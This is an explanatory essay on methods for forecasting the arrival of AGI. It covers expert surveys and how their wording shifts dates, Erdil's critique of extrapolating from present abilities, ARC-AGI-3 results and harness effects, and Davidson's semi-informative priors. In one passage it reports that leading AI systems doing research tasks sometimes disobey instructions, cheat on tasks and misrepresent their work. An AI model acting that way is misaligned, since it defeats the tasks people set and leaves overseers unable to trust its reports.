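# Forecasting AGI from research effort or from present capability

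## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Its arrival date matters to officials writing rules, investors deciding where to put money and laboratory heads planning research. Forecasts from surveys, forecasting panels and mathematical models range from the next few years to the next century.

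Forecasters draw on two kinds of evidence. One is research effort, meaning how much researchers' time, computing and money goes into AI, and which abilities and methods that work is improving. The other is present capability, or what AI systems can do when tested today. Forecasters have to add assumptions to get a date from either kind, and much of the dispute over AGI dates is about those assumptions. Some of it arises because people are predicting the dates of different events.

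### Rival targets

The target with the longest survey record is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked most of them when they expected HLMI, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher bar than AGI as defined above, because it covers every task, which on its face includes plumbing and surgery, and the machines must also be cheaper. The survey asked a smaller group about full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

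Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, who meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the US research organisation RAND. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky narrows the term to systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

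The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly updates its own forecasts, starts with a nearer milestone, the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system need not be good at law or medicine, so a forecast date for the automated coder is not a forecast date for AGI.

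The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the most carefully specified target, which comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast AGI indirectly, by estimating the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year of that agreement if it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming agreement happens, the median expert's year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 date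 without the 80%, but a panellist who held exactly those views would put only 40% on AGI by 2050, and would reach even odds some time between 2050 and 2065.

Surveys that use the same label can define it differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that also used the initials HLMI, in this case for "human-level machine intelligence", which it defined as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition doesn't require the machines to be cheaper than people or to do the remaining tasks.

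### How far the wording moves the date

The 2023 survey shows how much the choice of target can matter. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a curve to each set of answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047. For full automation of labour it reaches 50% in 2116. (Writers usually call these dates medians. They are the halfway points of a pooled forecast, which need not match the date that the middle respondent would give.)

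Sixty-nine years is a strangely long gap between two such similar targets. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The gap appears in both the first survey of the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the latest, whose respondents answered in December 2024, so it isn't an accident of one year's sample. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the latest dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

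Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labour group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of difficulties. Some respondents may also have been thinking about whether employers would adopt AI, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

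Karnofsky looked at the same pattern in the first survey and concluded, more bluntly, that the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions. In one of his examples, respondents dated the automation of AI research to about 2104 and HLMI to about 2061, though AI research is one of the tasks that HLMI covers. Different random groups answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But random groups should roughly agree, and these were about four decades apart.

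The HLMI estimate also depends on how the question was phrased. Half the respondents named the year in which the probability would reach a given level, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The first group's 50% point was 17 years ahead, around 2040, and the second group's was 34 years ahead, around 2057. The headline figure of 2047 combines the two. The phrasing alone could therefore put the estimate off by a decade or so, apart from any error in the researchers' judgment.

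The RAND review discloses that language models drafted most of its text, which people then checked and revised. Its survey dates are correct. The dates 2047 and 2116 match the 2023 survey, and 2060 and 2164 match the 2022 survey. Its account of what those dates refer to is less reliable. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question told respondents to avoid that reading. Their summary defines HLMI properly, but their methods chapter defines it much more weakly, as machines that do most human professions as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it makes the 69-year gap between the 2023 dates look like the gap between an easy milestone and a hard one. Both milestones in the 2023 survey are hard, and a good part of the gap probably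 comes from how people respond to the questions.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

The same review usefully sorts targets by the stage at which each one counts as reached. At the first stage, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built the system, and perhaps nobody outside can verify it. At the second, organisations have deployed the capability in widely used products and workflows. At the third, the capability has changed society enough that its effects on productivity, jobs or national security can be measured.

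HLMI and full automation of labour belong to the first stage, at least as Grace and colleagues worded them, and so does the automated coder. The Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI is closer to the second, because the system has to be for sale and within a cost limit. Transformative AI in its original sense belongs to the third. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

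The time between the stages is also uncertain. Electricity took two to four decades after its first adoption to raise productivity across US manufacturing, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The second figure is limited evidence, since signing up for a website is far easier than reorganising a factory, but software does spread without anyone having to rebuild the premises, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. One person can therefore consistently give dates a decade apart for capability and deployment. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives even odds by 2034 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It then estimates a separate "diffusion gap" before AI does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

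### Four grounds for a date

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment with AI, counted in operations (FLOP). Effective compute adjusts that amount for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the working time a skilled human would need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the evaluation organisation METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, at 80% success, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That figure refers to the time a skilled human would need for the task, not the time the model spent on it.

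Karnofsky uses the analogy of a pan of water at 150°F. Someone watching for bubbles would see no trend, but someone who knows that the water was at 70° a while ago and boils at 212° can tell that it is on its way to boiling. We can extend his analogy to separate the kinds of evidence used to forecast AGI. The temperature represents the current level of capability, the speed at which it rises represents the rate of change, the flame represents research effort, and the 62 degrees still to go represent the difficulty of what remains. Unlike the boiling point of water, the level of capability needed for AGI has to be estimated by forecasters.

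A hypothetical forecaster in late 2026 must predict when AGI will arrive, using only one of these kinds of evidence at a time.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, but sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of work, using more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on text-based tasks from across the US labour market. By the third quarter of 2025, models succeeded on more than 70% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A forecaster can conclude that AI handles a great deal of short desk work and still fails at a fair share of it. To name a year for AGI, however, she has only an impression of how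 near it is, and Karnofsky found that AI researchers' impressions differ radically even when they look at the same result. An online poll by Cybernews in October 2026 is weak evidence of similar disagreement, since it had only 103 respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the researchers polled thought that AGI already exists, while 52.4% thought that reaching it takes a fundamental breakthrough.

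Earlier scores on the same tasks let a forecaster estimate the rate of change and name a year. The success rate was roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and rose by about ten points over the next five quarters. Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends persist, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. There are two reasons to hesitate before treating that as a date for AGI. First, a straight line through the two scores would pass 100% during 2029, which is impossible, so progress has to slow and the forecaster has to choose how. Second, the projection covers text tasks done to a minimally sufficient standard, which is a lower bar than matching skilled humans at most cognitive work.

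A forecaster without capability scores can still look at research effort. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. If, as a hypothetical example, cumulative research effort has always doubled every two years and continues to do so, the next two years will contain as much research as all previous years combined. If enough research eventually produces AGI, she should expect it sooner than someone who only counts the years in which it has failed to appear. But she still can't tell whether it will take one more doubling or ten.

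It is also not obvious how to add up effort. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if each input in turn had been halved. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort was among the changes that would have slowed it least. The answers varied widely, and some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question, so this is weak evidence about the inputs' relative importance. But it is enough reason to doubt that researcher-years and dollars of hardware can be added together without some argument about their relative worth.

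**The difficulty of what remains** gives the forecaster an estimate of the distance to AGI, often expressed in compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model used the brain's computing capacity as its main yardstick. The Direct Approach, a model from the research group Epoch, instead uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Such an estimate gives only the number of operations AGI needs. To get a year, the forecaster must also predict how fast compute will grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the Direct Approach, with default inputs based on past trends, gives a median of 2036 for transformative AI.

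In practice, few forecasters keep the four grounds this separate. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons, a measure of capability, to set the effective compute its model assumes an automated coder will need, so an error in the measurement becomes an error in the estimated difficulty. Effort and capability have also begun to overlap in the laboratories. Those 5.7 agent workdays count as research effort, but agents can contribute them only because they are now capable enough, and an agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a researcher's. A forecaster may be counting the same fact twice if she moves her date earlier because the agents are capable, and then earlier again because so much additional labour is going into research.

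## Whether present abilities show how far away AGI is

Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that the list of things AI still cannot do is a poor guide to how far away AGI is, and that forecasters who rely on it will usually expect too little progress. Erdil wrote the essay in March 2025 for Epoch, the research group behind the Direct Approach.

### Erdil's argument

His first premise is that most of the future economic gains from AI will come from tasks that AI cannot yet do, or does very badly. When he wrote, he included remote work and robotics among these tasks.

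The second premise concerns measurement. On tasks like these, this year's systems and last year's all score close to zero, so a forecaster has no trend to project. If the forecaster projects a straight line anyway, the result may be a date decades or centuries away. Erdil gives such projections no weight because benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to rise in a straight line.

Forecasters rely on what they can see, and picture future AI as a cheaper, better version of today's AI that gradually extends to related tasks. In 2025, that meant better chatbots and image generators. If most of the gains lie elsewhere, this picture omits most of them.

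A row of zeros doesn't show whether the wait for an ability will be short or long, so the lack of a trend doesn't by itself make a forecast too low. The pessimism comes from what the forecaster assumes in place of a trend. If she assumes that the tasks at zero will stay there, she can only err by predicting too little progress, since AI as a field rarely loses an ability. If she instead estimates how often new abilities will appear, her estimate may as easily be too high as too low. Erdil's criticism therefore applies to forecasters who treat the range of tasks AI can do as more or less fixed, and he needs examples to show that forecasters really do this.

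(His own preference is to estimate the difficulty of each task from what the human brain needs to do it. A calculation from the computing that evolution used gives him at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.)

### The forecasts he criticises

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, returned to an AI conference in 2012. The demonstration that most impressed him was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% relevant to what mattered in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that over the previous twenty years his area of AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, including those twenty, and Hanson concluded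 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

Hanson kept asking people until 2017. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applied the same calculation to his roughly fifteen answers and got a median of 372 years until human-level AI, counted from 2020. For 107 machine learning researchers who had answered a similar question in 2016, it got 36 years. Much of this tenfold gap seems to come from who was asked. The answers of the eight researchers with at least twenty years in their field implied 142 years, while those of the 69 with less than ten years implied 24. If progress has sped up, a veteran's average includes slow decades that a newcomer never saw. Newcomers may also overrate the work done since they joined the field.

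Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating, which undermines a method that assumes a constant pace. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that some respondents who reported no acceleration may still expect the fraction completed to grow exponentially, but not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration. For example, a field that has come 10% of the way in twenty years needs another 180 years at a constant pace, but about 17 if the fraction doubles every five years.

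The table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) also contains answers that now look wrong. In 2017 Thore Husfeldt put progress in "human-understandable explanation" at under 0.5% in twenty years, which implies a wait of about four thousand years. About five years later ChatGPT was explaining things to millions of people, although Husfeldt may have meant something stricter by explanation.

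Erdil's next two cases concern the kind of task that forecasters expected AI to do. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how vulnerable different jobs were to computers. In the passage Erdil quotes, they reasoned that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, so computers would do best where people could specify the problem and measure success. Deep learning proved the premise about rules wrong, since language models do many tasks by computations that nobody wrote down or understands. But Frey and Osborne were still partly right about which tasks would suit computers, more so than Erdil's framing suggests. He grants that a clear measure of success still matters, though now because it lets developers improve a model by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

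The economics book *Prediction Machines* based its account of AI on the mid-2010s, when most systems learned from labelled examples to predict labels for new ones. It described the advance as a fall in the cost of prediction. Erdil says that generative AI overturned this account. The term "prediction machine" arguably still fits a language model, which developers train to predict the next word, but it would have given a forecaster little help. Few people in 2016 would have guessed that cheaper prediction of words would produce working computer programs.

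A table in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, shows how far attention has shifted. Erdil notes that it contains none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics. This is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because the table was meant to describe the present, judging by the title. Ng did make a partial forecast, quoted in *The State of Artificial Intelligence* in 2017, that AI could do, now or soon, anything that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. That rule allowed for more tasks of the same length, but it didn't cover when AI would manage tasks that take a minute or an hour.

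### Acemoglu's arithmetic

The most influential of the five cases is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of what AI will add to the US economy over ten years. Erdil reconstructs it like this:

- Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
- Employers would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, a figure that comes from a study of computer vision. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks.
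- Automation saves about 30% of the labour cost of a task, and labour is about half of the total cost, so the total saving is 15%.

Erdil converts the 15% cost saving into a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1 = 17.6%, then multiplies it by the 4.6% share of tasks affected to get 0.8%. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) simply multiplies the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving. With Erdil's rounded inputs, that gives 4.6% × 15% = 0.69%, close to the 0.71% that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes from Acemoglu's draft.

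But Erdil mislabels the result when he says Acemoglu expects economic output to rise by 0.7%. The 0.71% is the rise in total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's figure for output itself as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. That is roughly double, but still tiny compared with any forecast of growth from AGI.

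It also doesn't answer Erdil's main complaint. The 20% and the 23% describe what AI could do, or could do profitably, in 2023 and 2024, and the calculation keeps both figures fixed for ten years. The arithmetic would also allow for AI affecting 60% of tasks and employers finding it worth automating 70% of those. With the same 15% saving, productivity would then rise by 6.3%, about nine times as much. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the related objection that the paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important channels.

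Acemoglu did consider harder tasks, and they lowered his productivity estimate to below 0.55%. He reasons that the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and that later gains will have to come partly from tasks where success depends on context and nobody can measure it objectively. Erdil agrees that the hard tasks lie ahead, but he thinks they hold most of the value, while Acemoglu expects less from each one.

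### Progress that does not show

Hanson's calculation needs at least a scale from no ability to human ability, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone can draw one. He points out that computers played chess better than any human long before they could reliably tell cats from dogs. They did not progress at regular intervals from a fourth-grade science exam to a fifth-grade exam and so on up to Nobel-worthy research. He also imagines AI matching the hardest thinking of insects, then of mice, then of monkeys. In that case, it might not match a fourth-grader until the very end, and a forecaster waiting for signs of scientific ability would see almost nothing until AI was very close to human ability.

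He makes the same point by comparing AI to a child. Someone who had never seen a person grow up could watch a child from birth to the age of eight without knowing that she was a third of the way to being able to start a business or make a scientific discovery. We know roughly what becomes of eight-year-olds because we have seen many grow up, but nobody has yet seen an AI develop into AGI.

Karnofsky is willing to forecast from trends, but he wants an underlying quantity that grows regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models. In January 2020 there were few COVID-19 cases and hardly any visible disruption, but the case count was growing exponentially, and some people projected it forward and foresaw a global emergency. Using similar methods, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. The COVID forecasters had an advantage he lacked, because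 they could count hospital beds and so knew roughly how many cases would be too many.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) goes further and claims that even the experts will not see AGI coming. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mostly because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He cites a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which a room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky expects many signs before AGI but none that works as an alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what each sign means.

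Yudkowsky takes his historical cases from flight and nuclear physics. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting net energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether the achievement is fifty years away or two.

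How strongly researchers' bafflement suggests that AGI is far away depends on how much more likely they are to feel baffled when it is far than when it is near. Suppose they would have a 90% chance of feeling baffled if AGI were twenty years off and an 80% chance if it were five years off. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely, and then learned that researchers were baffled, should raise the probability of the longer wait only to 53%.

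Yudkowsky doesn't give those percentages, and we can't work them out from his cases, which are all inventions that arrived soon after someone dismissed them. To know how much evidence a dismissal provides, we would also need to count the people who said "fifty years" and were right, and he accepts that there were many. His cases do show that the people closest to an invention can misjudge it badly a few years before it arrives.

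Yudkowsky also has some evidence of a different kind, from a conference panel where well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. From the floor, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. Their examples were a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI then scored 50% to 60% on the schemas, and the panellist who gave that example was confident that it would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months a new method had reached about 70%, which was still below that range but much closer to it. Yudkowsky complains that people who can say what AI won't do in ten years should find it easy to say what it won't do in two.

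Hanson disagrees about how much warning we would get. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he thinks AI is unlikely to advance in lumps large enough for human-level AI to arrive without much notice. The main disagreement may be about how general ability grows. If it is the sum of many small advances, a low level today means that many of them remain, and we'll see them coming. If a few missing insights hold back many abilities at once, scores can stay near zero and then jump.

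### A low score that did not last

We can check the claim about near-zero scores against results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026. Its simple-looking puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark was released, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

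A forecaster in March had no way to get from the first number to the second. Part of the trouble was the scoring rule, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the benchmark, sets out. For each level that a system completes, the score is the square of its efficiency:

(actions a typical human player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only 25% of the credit. A system that finished every level but took fourteen times as many actions as the baseline would score about 0.5%, the same as one that solved almost nothing.

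The low scores also partly reflected the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves as the game went on. When OpenAI let its GPT-5.6 Sol model keep its reasoning and summarise the older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company benefits from a higher score, but the change is large, and a forecaster relying on the official figure would have mistaken a large effect of the harness for a lack of ability in the model.

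The harness matters just as much for the September result. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one by TNW, compared that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still enormous.

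With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize itself had expected that AI might need many more actions than a person, even when it solved a game. It now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that has worked out how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as people do. That would explain why early scores give so little warning, since a model that has almost worked out the rules and one that has made no progress on them can both score near zero.

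ARC-AGI is only one benchmark, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says its designers meant it to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so they looked for tasks on which current systems would score low. A rapid rise from that low start does not show how often scores on ordinary work will do the same.

A score of 62.7% also doesn't mean that a system is about two-thirds of the way to AGI. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Yudkowsky gives a more general reason for caution about high scores: people don't know beforehand which tasks have simple solutions, so the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be ones whose difficulty people overestimated. For example, Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997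 taught us more about chess than about how far away AGI was.

### How far the argument reaches

Erdil chose the five cases himself, and they are less damning than he implies. Ng was describing the present. Acemoglu's decade runs to about 2034 and Hanson's century into the 2110s, so neither forecast has failed yet, though Hanson's now looks unlikely. Hanson also drew his numbers from a poor sample, which Open Philanthropy described as people he "happened to ask". Only Frey and Osborne and *Prediction Machines* were clearly wrong, and they were wrong more about how AI would work than about dates.

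In other cases, progress was slow. Open Philanthropy summarises a 1973 survey in which almost all of the computer scientists correctly expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years. In 2014 the roboticist Aaron Dollar told Hanson that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way in twenty years, so a forecaster who expected a sudden jump in any of those years would have been wrong.

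Erdil can answer that a few examples are enough to support part of his claim. If ARC-AGI-3 scores can rise from almost nothing to more than half in six months, a score near zero doesn't rule out a short wait. But he also claims that we should expect people who extrapolate from present abilities to underestimate AI dramatically. That claim depends on how often they are wrong and by how much, which five chosen examples can't establish.

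Erdil does think extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, so his argument against it applies to fewer tasks as AI improves. AI already succeeds at most of the short text-based tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, so by Erdil's own rule forecasters should now project the trend for work like that. His warning still applies to tasks where AI's performance is near zero, and its importance for AGI depends on which abilities AI still lacks.

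Rejecting a bad reason to expect AGI late doesn't give a reason to expect it soon, and Erdil's own dates are not especially early. Seven weeks after the first essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about twenty years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance within ten. Erdil also applies his doubts about forecasting from present ability to people who expect AGI within a few years. They see five years of rapid progress, feel that little is left to do, and conclude that the rest will go quickly. "Which trend do we extrapolate?" he asks, since no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work.

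Erdil extrapolates from revenue. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely, and asks when the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA would reach that sum. It would take seven or eight years if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but about 250 years if annualised revenue keeps rising by about $20 billion each quarter, as it had since early 2023. Erdil calls the 250-year figure clearly too pessimistic and the shorter one unrealistic, and draws a curve between them on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He chose the 30% by judgment, and says that any allowance for a slowdown would still put full automation decades away.

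## Turning years of research into a probability

A forecaster can also ignore what AI can currently do. Suppose someone went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, and each year learned only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. What probability should she give to AGI by a particular date? Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates this probability almost entirely from research effort.

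Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. This definition is stricter than one that requires only doing most cognitive work as well as skilled humans. His main results are the probabilities, as of the end of 2020, of reaching AGI by the end of 2036.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is then (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

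If each year of AI research is a trial, the field had 65 failures from 1956 to 2020, counting both of those years. The chance of AGI in 2021 was then 1/67. To get the chance by 2036, we multiply the chances of failing in each of the next 16 years:

66/67 × 67/68 × … × 81/82 = 66/82

That leaves 16/82, or about 20%, for success.

Davidson thinks this is too high because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any research had happened, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. It would be 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

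The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the comments on the forum post announcing Davidson's work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers were themselves wildly optimistic in hoping for a significant advance from ten people in two months. He also showed that the choice of time unit soon stops mattering. If we assume no AGI before 2028, counting in days or years gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

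Davidson replied that success so early would be very rare and perhaps unprecedented. Even in his list of some of the best examples of fast, dramatic technical progress, reaching the milestone took more than 50 years on average. He accepted the point about units, but noted that they stop mattering only after Laplace's rule implies that AGI should almost certainly exist already. Someone applying the rule in 1956 would have given a 98% chance of AGI by the end of 2020, which is a good reason not to trust the rule's next prediction.

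### The general form

Davidson keeps the repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose how hopeful to be at the start. The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance she gives to success on the first unit of research effort, before seeing any failure. The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how firmly she holds that estimate. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

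Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. (Formally, her belief about the unknown chance of success is a beta distribution with mean *f*, and a larger *v* makes it narrower.)

Suppose *f* is 1/100 and fifty years of research fail. With *v* = 10, the yearly chance of success falls only to 1/105, which Davidson thinks is too small a change. With *v* = 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which he thinks is too large a change, since fifty failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100. He prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1, which lowers the chance to 1/150.

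When *v* is 1, the fractions cancel as they did for Laplace, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's best guess for *f*, with a year as the trial, is 1/300. At the end of 2020, there had been 65 failures and 16 years remained, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(300 + 65 + 15) = 16/380, or about 4%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the same inputs will give 10/(300 + 71 + 9) = 10/380, or about 2.6%. Nearly all of that fall comes from having fewer years left, since the yearly chance only drops from 1/365 to 1/371.

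(Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful illustrated guide, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. This seems to confuse the input with the result. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about 15% by 2036.)

The 65 years of failure lower the estimate only slightly. If we ignored them, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 16/315, or 5.1%, instead of 4.2%. Someone who expected in 1956 that AGI would take about three centuries has no reason to be surprised that it didn't come in 65 years, which weakens the common argument that AGI can't be close because researchers have been trying for so long. To reach a very low probability, she needs to have thought from the start that AGI was very hard. With *f* at 1/1,000, for example, the chance by 2036 is 1.5%. Failure lowers the estimate much more for someone who started out optimistic. With Laplace's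 *f* of 1/2, it cuts the chance of success within 16 years from 94% to 20%.

One could argue for starting the count before 1956, because people have wanted to automate their work since ancient times. Counting every year equally from 5000 BC lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%. A year in the Bronze Age contained very little technical progress, though, so Davidson weights each year by growth in French income per person, his rough measure of progress at the technological frontier. The years before 1956 then amount to about 139 modern years, and the chance by 2036 is 3.1% with *f* at 1/300.

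### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson chooses *f* by working backwards from how often projects that resemble AGI succeed. For example, if he thinks such a project has a 25% chance of success within a century, *f* must be about 1/300. He uses four groups of comparable cases, called reference classes.

| Reference class | What it suggests for *f* | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a conservative reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
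| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative, though it has the best data |

The top row is based on eleven achievements that took a median of 75 years. All eleven succeeded, so a forecaster who based estimates on them alone would be too optimistic. Davidson's conservative reading tries to correct for that. The class of technologies under development in 2020 helps catch implausible estimates. If ten fields are each trying to build something transformative, and the method implies that several will succeed within a decade, then *f* is too high. A reader of the forum post suggested adding mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality,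 and Davidson agreed that the method should apply to them too.

He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He settles on an *f* between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036, and says others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

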